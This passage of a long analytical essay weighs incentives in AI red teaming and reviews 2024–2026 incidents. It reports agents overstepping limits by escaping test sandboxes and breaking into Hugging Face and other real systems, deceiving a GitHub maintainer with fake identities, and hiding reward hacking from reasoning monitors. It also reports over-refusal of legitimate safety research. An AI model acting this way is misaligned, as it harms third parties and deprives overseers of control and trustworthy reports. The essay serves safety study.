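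None of this shows how companies divide their own testing budgets. Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. That would cover only a few engineers' salaries. A company could pay outsiders to look for data leaks and still have most of its own testers looking for slurs.

### When managers want the defenders to win

Employees are rewarded by their managers, who may not welcome every finding. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and in four cases the testing came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem can require expensive rework and delay the release.

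One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team attacked weather-prediction software and made it produce fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, which managers thought might work as social media promotion. The team also got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw, and the managers, by then furious, ordered the team to stop.

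In that case, managers liked the finding that anyone could see, which caused them no trouble, and suppressed the one that raised doubts about the design, which might have forced them to rebuild the product.

Other testers had little freedom to look for serious flaws. One worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor online opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, a four-person team discussed only the keywords its members had received. An engineer at a shopping platform said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would then leave it alone and being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

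Red teams were also often junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such testers may find it hard to insist on delaying a release.

These accounts come from a few people, more than half of whom had been red teaming for less than a year. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, and testers at the largest American companies may have more independence. In a more encouraging account, a company that made a therapy chatbot arranged for human counselors to support test users who showed signs of distress.

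Developers outside China have the same conflict of interest. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, mostly by large Western developers. Testers found problematic behavior in all six, but none of the findings stopped a release. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to block it. The developers may have fixed the problems well enough to release the models safely, but they often gave too few details of their fixes to tell.

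### Findings a company can use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a company might prefer some findings to others. If its testers get a model to produce dangerous-looking text, the company can avoid bad press by training the model to stop, so it has good reason to test thoroughly.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, however, that a company is better off not finding out how useful its model would be to a determined attacker. To find out, its testers would have to build the best attack they could. If the attack worked and the company couldn't prevent it, the company would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that helps hackers.

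Their example is an OpenAI study of biological threats. They praise it for comparing people who used a language model with people who used the internet, which earlier studies had not done. But it covered only a few hours of information gathering, and didn't test whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, materials and equipment.

Some of the bounty rules fit this explanation. OpenAI says it may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition makes sense for a program meant to get flaws fixed, but it excludes a finding that a model makes criminals more effective in ways no patch would prevent.

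The explanation is weaker where a company can do something about a dangerous ability. After finding that a model was good at hacking, Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release for several months while it strengthened its safeguards. A company may even profit from such a finding. A model that can break into computers may impress customers who want capable coding agents, and Bender and Hanna argue that warnings of doom work as advertising. If they are right, outside testers should check whether companies exaggerate grave threats as well as whether they neglect them.

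### The company's losses and everyone else's

A company and the public can rank the same two failures differently. As an invented example, suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that has a 60% chance of producing a widely reported offensive output and a 2% chance of helping someone carry out a major attack that would not otherwise have happened.

| Failure | Chance | Loss to the company | Loss to others | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to others |
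|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive output | 60% | $20 million | $1 million | $12 million | $0.6 million |
| Assisted attack | 2% | $10 million | $2 billion | $0.2 million | $40 million |

The company has 60 times as much to lose from the offensive output as from the attack, while everyone else has about 67 times as much to lose from the attack as from the offensive output. Both sides can therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what to test first.

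Better evidence about the attack wouldn't change the company's ranking. Even if the attack were certain to happen, it would cost the company $10 million, less than the $12 million the company expects to lose from the offensive output. The company would rank the attack first only if it had to bear more of the damage. With these figures, the two failures would cost the company the same amount if it had to pay about 30% of other people's losses from both.

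The public's ranking does depend on how likely an attack is. If the chance is below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, other people's expected loss from an attack falls below the $0.6 million they lose from the offensive output, which then becomes the bigger problem for them too. Nobody can measure the likelihood of a rare attack well enough to be sure whether it is above or below that threshold. Including the company's own losses brings the total for the offensive output to $12.6 million, and the ranking then changes at about 0.6%.

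Testing for the costlier harm isn't always better, because testing may do little to prevent it. Suppose a month's work could cut the chance of the offensive output from 60% to 40%, or the chance of the attack from 2% to 1.9%. The first saves the company $4 million and everyone else $0.2 million, while the second saves the company $10,000 and everyone else $2 million. The public would still prefer the second, but the first saves more in total. A critic who wants a company to change its priorities therefore needs some evidence that testing for grave threats would reduce them.

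### Who should test what companies neglect

Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead red teaming, and the invented figures partly support them. The company already has a $12 million incentive to look for offensive outputs, so an outsider who spends a month looking for them will probably repeat much of its work. A month spent testing for the attack is more likely to add something, since the company has little reason to pay for that testing.

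One reply is that companies fund their safety teams partly because they fear embarrassment. Once a company has hired testers and built filters and monitoring to prevent a scandal, it can also use them against graver threats. Microsoft's red team, for instance, uses the same kind of threat model for biased pictures and server flaws. If outsiders persuaded the public to stop caring about offensive outputs, companies might cut some of that funding rather than spend it on anything better.

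An assisted attack could also cause a scandal. If the chance of an attack is 2%, the company would have to expect it to cost $600 million for it to matter as much as the offensive output. A very large AI company might lose that much in customers and market value if investigators traced a disaster to its model. But investigators might never make the connection, since criminals have no reason to reveal which model helped them, while a screenshot of a slur usually shows whose chatbot wrote it.

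Reputation may also have less effect on companies that are trying to catch up. The shopping-platform engineer in *Organization Matters* thought that leaders such as Microsoft were able to emphasize security strongly, while their competitors mostly wanted to avoid mistakes and keep their users. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that one company might respond to the fear of bad press by funding a serious safety team, while another might just make a keyword list.

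The reply therefore gives companies a good reason to keep testing for visible failures, but it doesn't show that they will test enough for less visible ones. A stronger objection to relying on outsiders is that they have their own incentives. An academic who needs publications or a freelancer who lives on bounties can't easily spend a year on an attack that may not work.

Outsiders also need access. Feffer and colleagues found that experts sometimes got versions of a model without its safeguards, while crowds used the ordinary interface. Testers may need legal protection too, because they take a personal risk when they test a company that hasn't promised not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise, called a safe harbor, in 67% of disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

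Funders may also influence outside testers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that, until shortly before they wrote in 2024, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups with a small number of funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and treats AI risk as a priority. Members of a US House committee had also complained that NIST and the government's AI Safety Institute were not open about how they planned to fund outside evaluations. A funder's interest doesn't make a result wrong, but testers whose grants depend on bioweapons being a danger have a reason to find that danger, much as companies have a reason not to find it.

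A company has little reason to look for failures that harm other people far more than they harm the company. These include catastrophic ones, such as help with a major attack, and smaller ones, such as a tenant-screening tool that quietly rejects people from one neighborhood. An outsider with no laboratory or special access could probably do more about the screening tool, by sending it matched applications that differ only in the address.

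## Whether a model that avoids offensive answers is safer in other ways

If training a model to avoid offensive answers also made it less likely to help with an attack or act against its operators, it would matter much less which harm a company tested for first. Scott Alexander's argument from lack of control applies only to companies that fail to prevent slurs.

### What each side predicts

Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of examples of refusing to write slurs. The model might learn something broad, such as considering who could get hurt, which should also make it less likely to leak files or attack a stranger's computer. It might instead learn only that certain words earn a low rating, and the other failures would continue as before. Or it might learn to hide whatever its trainers penalize, which would make visible failures rarer and others harder to find.

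To test whether training a model to avoid offensive answers also makes it safer in other ways, researchers could train only one of two identical copies this way, then give both the same tests for data leaks, sabotage and attacks on outsiders. Comparing the scores of different models can't settle the question, because a careful developer's model may do well on tests for both slurs and cyberattacks because the developer works hard on both, even if neither kind of training affects the other.

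None of the studies below tests whether a model that avoids offensive answers is safer in other ways, so any link has to be inferred. The studies show how models behave when they can identify an act as harmful, what happens when training penalizes the visible signs of a problem, and which lessons carry over from one situation to another.

### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks turned off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude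 Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

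The test conditions explain part of this. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. During a long task, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator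 in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's output more often than not described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore stopped most of the attacks that evidence of harm to a person had not. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

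Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, along with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

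Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it affected what the model concluded, but they lacked the information about its training to confirm this.

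A red team that only asked Mythos 5 about attacking strangers would often have received the right answer. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a chatbot's answers to predict how an agent will act. But the researchers didn't measure whether Mythos 5 writes slurs, so we can't tell from this result whether training against slurs would have made the attack more or less likely.

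### Two ways to score zero

The same team built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in the models' written reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
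| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on an attack because it couldn't get an email account or get past the puzzle GitHub uses to block automated sign-ups. A more capable model might have done both. A team that reported only the percentages would miss why the models held back, just as a team that only counts refusals can't tell whether a model recognized a harm or lacked the knowledge to cause it.

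Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the fall from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. The later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack a target it believed was real, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

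### Penalizing what trainers can see

Google found evidence for the third possibility, that training can hide a failure, when it studied one of its own mistakes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior, such as plans for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, what the model wrote in its reasoning accidentally affected a penalty for shortcuts.

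Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this and might have thought the penalty was working.

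If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone reading the reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts as at the start.

Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run, though two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a released model. According to Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

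Training a chatbot not to write slurs removes a harm, because the slurs are themselves harmful. But if a company also treats slurs as a sign that it has poor control over the chatbot, the training removes that warning too.

A model can also mislead a monitor without keeping quiet. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in one of the earlier break-ins by the company's models, because the model's mistaken reasoning made them look legitimate. However, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the attack on the GitHub project immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

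### Which lessons carry over

Some safety training does carry over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models. One method trained a model only to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own and could misbehave. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

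The researchers also tried the more obvious method of training a model on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but its results on separate audits of its behavior did not.

This suggests that carry-over depends on how a company fixes visible failures. If a company collects embarrassing screenshots and trains its model to refuse those requests, it can expect fewer screenshots of the same kind, and perhaps little else. Teaching the model why a slur hurts people might bring broader benefits, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test offensive language. The Mythos 5 replays are also a reason for caution, because that model could often explain why an attack was wrong and still carried it out.

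Bad behavior learned in one task can also carry over to others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. The models used the same tricks on new tasks, other models could learn the tricks from them, and the behavior became more frequent as models became more capable. A company could therefore remove every slur from its chatbot's answers while another part of the training, such as a badly designed coding exercise, taught the model to cheat.

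Red teams could help by checking the training exercises as well as the finished model. A coding exercise that rewards the model for faking a result would rank low on any list of embarrassing harms, because users never see it.

### Scores that don't move together

Comparisons between models also suggest that safety has more than one dimension. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

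The two Google models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold, although the company presumably applied similar rules about offensive content to both. A company's reputation for polite chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how often one of its agents will cheat. OpenAI's results also vary by test. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on Gray Swan's tracker, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest attack rate in AISI's exercises. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, or cheating on a task and attacking an outsider may be separate problems. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same version through both tests.

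Google's newer models show how visible harms can decline while potential damage grows. According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at withholding forbidden content and answering questions about physical and mental health. It was also less likely to overreach, for example by continuing with a task it couldn't do. This pattern fits the view that avoiding offensive answers makes a model safer in other ways, although Google may have worked on each problem separately.

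But Google also couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. Argon behaved better than its predecessor in ordinary use but was more capable of serious harm, and a test for offensive answers would have detected only the improvement in behavior. Mowshowitz adds that Google sometimes compared Argon with one older model and sometimes with another, whichever made Argon look better.

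The tests may make a high refusal score look more meaningful than it is. Research published in 2026 found that common safety test sets rely on overtly alarming wording, so a model can score well by reacting to the words rather than the intent. In November 2026, Anthropic warned of a similar weakness in safety scores from tests that send a model one prompt and grade one reply. Such tests also can't detect a failure like Mythos 5's, which appeared only over many steps of a long task.

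### The cost of refusing too much

A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse harmless requests that contain them. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues designed XSTest in 2023 to measure this. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. Llama 2 is obsolete, but the test is still useful for checking whether a model that refuses many unsafe requests also refuses safe ones.

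Newer models have had the same trouble with more specialized work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were so cautious that they frequently refused to take part in legitimate safety research. Red teams that use AI models to write test attacks could also be refused, because their requests look much like an attacker's.

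In a later round of tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused such work substantially less often than earlier models had. Neither started any sabotage on its own, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6. The institute couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. A red team that measured only refusals would have seen that the newer models were more useful, but not that one of them was more likely to continue sabotage.

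To see how much over-refusal might be worth accepting, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful. Suppose also that a strict version refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, while a lenient version refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 29,970 |
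| Lenient | 5 | 1,998 |

The strict version prevents four more harmful answers but adds 27,972 refusals, or about 7,000 for each harmful answer it prevents. Few people would accept that many refusals to stop a model from producing slurs, but many would if each harmful answer could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A company that sets one level of caution for both will probably be too strict about slurs, too lenient about weapons, or both. To set them separately, it needs to measure, for each kind of harm, how often its model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses legitimate requests from people such as novelists, biology students and safety researchers.

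## Which harms have occurred and whether testers had looked for them

The cases since 2024 don't fit well with either the view that offensive outputs mostly hurt companies or the view that grave threats are speculative. Under the first view, the public record should contain many scandals and few injured people, and under the second, few serious attacks and few AI agents acting against their operators. In several cases, a developer had tested for roughly the right kind of harm, but under conditions unlike those in which it occurred.

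### Two scandals over pictures

In February 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of multiracial soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Of the failures on record, this is about the closest to a purely embarrassing one. The pictures offended people and made Google look foolish, but they didn't expose anyone's data or help anyone commit a crime. The critics can fairly cite the case as an example of a company that worried about how its pictures would look. But a little more testing for this kind of failure would also have spared Google the embarrassment. A tester who tried a few dozen historical prompts would probably have seen how Google's correction for bias changed the pictures.

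In early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real people. Such images harm the people in them whether or not a newspaper reports it, and those people may never have used Grok. A red team that judged failures by the bad press they would bring might have ranked this alongside the soldiers, despite that difference.

The Grok failure was also easy to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about intimate images made without consent two years earlier. A team could also have found the risk by listing assets and actors, as in the office example, if it had counted strangers' dignity as an asset. Cases like this give the strongest support to people who want testers to look for visible harms, because the output that caused the scandal was also what harmed people.

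### An update that tried too hard to please

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

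OpenAI described the tests the update had passed. Automated tests of the model's abilities and personality looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, the company also checked for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

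None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts who chatted with the model before release said it felt slightly off. The company had to weigh their unease against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this failure because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. The same preference therefore influenced both the model's training and its approval.

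OpenAI didn't say how many people the update harmed, and harm from a few days of bad advice would be hard to trace. The case involved no attack, so a team that thinks mainly about attackers would have missed the problem. So would a team that tested for slurs, because flattery offends hardly anyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to include ordinary users in the threat model would have helped more, provided testers had considered angry or frightened users who wanted the chatbot to agree. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a release. It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

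### Chatbots and people in crisis

The most serious claims that chatbots have harmed users are now before the courts. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyer says the chatbot offered to help him write a farewell letter. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that it was not the direct cause of his death and blamed "unauthorized, unintended, and improper use," according to *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025).

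Raine's case is one of 12 against OpenAI that a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate in early 2026. The motion behind that order, summarized in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight of the cases. Five of those claim wrongful death, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI to continue. It alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three suits from October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two from people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT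 as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

These are allegations, and the rulings so far have been procedural. The April ruling decided only that the case could proceed alongside a related one in state court. An earlier suit against another chatbot maker, Character Technologies, settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed basic questions still open, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether the US Constitution protects its output as speech.

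The deaths happened, but it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any of them. Overall suicide statistics can't establish this either. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would die by suicide in an ordinary year. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, 100 more people would die, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation between years. If it also prevented 100 other suicides, the total wouldn't change. Transcripts of individual conversations are probably better evidence, and lawsuits are one of the few ways for people outside the company to see them.

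OpenAI was checking its models' answers about suicide, so testers had looked for this harm at least in part. But in August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safety training can weaken over a long conversation. A model may refer someone to a hotline at first but fail to do so after many messages, and a test with one question and one answer would miss that failure.

Wang and colleagues had recommended testing long conversations, but they were thinking of users who set out to wear down the safeguards. The two sides dispute whether Raine was such a user. OpenAI says he broke its terms of use, while the family's lawyer says he used ChatGPT exactly as the company programmed it to work. A red team can test both cases without settling the dispute, by running the same 300-message conversation once with a tester trying to get around the safeguards and once with a tester playing a user who is only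 lonely.

### Criminals and government hackers

Much of the public evidence about deliberate misuse comes from AI companies' reports on their own users. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and sorts them into seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Google has also said that criminal hackers used AI to find and weaponize a software flaw (Pan, *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*).

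Anthropic had been testing for this ability before it reported the attack. The company says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began such tests in February 2025 with 40 hacking challenges. In each, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests show what a model can do, which helps a company decide how closely to watch its users, but they don't stop attackers. The operations in the September report ended because a team at Anthropic found and disrupted them, which supports Wang and colleagues' advice to test a company's monitoring too.

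The reports support the argument that testing should start from real adversaries, because they show that such adversaries use AI. They are weaker evidence of how much damage AI adds. A company can count only the operations it noticed on its own service, so it misses anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Even a complete count would not measure the marginal risk, because some attackers would have managed without AI. The company also has reasons to publish, since such a report makes it look vigilant and its model look powerful.

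Still, each case gives red teams a real attacker to study, which many jailbreak papers do not. These reports are a good starting point for the attacker profiles that Sinha and colleagues recommend.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, in order to cheat on a test. Before then, an AI agent acting against its operators was one of the easiest grave threats to dismiss as speculation.

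OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. To see their full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its products, and it ran the models in an environment meant to have no direct internet access.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running these models escaped on July 8 through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke in, ran their own commands on 41 of the machines or processes that handle its datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) had earlier said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths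 for a narrow goal.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first and reported it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributing it to an AI agent whose owner it couldn't identify. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models its customers download. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and went to the police. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

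OpenAI had received several warnings before then:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package software, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw part of this.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after the package software had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

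The agents escaped again the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI now says some early signs could have led to a faster response.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that expert assessments and test scores had already led the research group to expect that the models could carry out an attack of this kind. The hacking test did not measure whether a model would try to leave the exercise and attack a third party to get a better score. OpenAI relied on the isolated environment to contain any model that tried.

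A simple threat model of the exercise itself could have led testers to ask the question. The actor is the AI model, the entry point is whatever connects the test machines to anything else, and the assets include every system reachable through it. OpenAI says the safeguards in its released products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. Those safeguards were off during the test, when the company knew least about what the model would do.

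The incident also added to the evidence that over-refusal can hinder victims as they respond to a grave threat. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack.

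### Four break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the four break-ins already mentioned. The details in the table come from Anthropic's July report and, for Opus 4.6, from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

| Model | What it did | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
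| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally disabled its practice target, tried eight times to quit, then attacked a stranger's machine | Administrator access, more credentials and one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data |
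| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software | Fifteen systems that ran the package, and through one of them a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach its own | One company's internet-facing application |

In all four cases the instructions falsely stated that the model had no internet access. The contractor Irregular had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left the connection open. Models from three other developers also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes Google's cases, CTV News reported one at Meta, and OpenAI disclosed one of its own. One contractor's mistake thus affected four of the largest AI companies, which suggests that outside testing adds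 little independence if companies all hire the same contractor.

The damage was smaller than at Hugging Face, but the victims were less able to respond. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had revised that view, concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its new analysis found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuit of the task. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos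 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about those figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

Anthropic's testers had seen milder forms of both problems. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. But the company's pre-release testing had not revealed anything this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that contained signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. It has since added one.

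People who put grave threats first can now point to real organizations that an AI agent broke into without being asked to. Their critics can rightly reply that the testing caused the harm. Testers gave capable models a hacking task, removed the safeguards and left them a way to reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, which allowed internet access deliberately, had a similar result. The harm to Hugging Face and the other victims should be counted against testing for grave threats, just as testers' distress should be counted against testing for hate speech.

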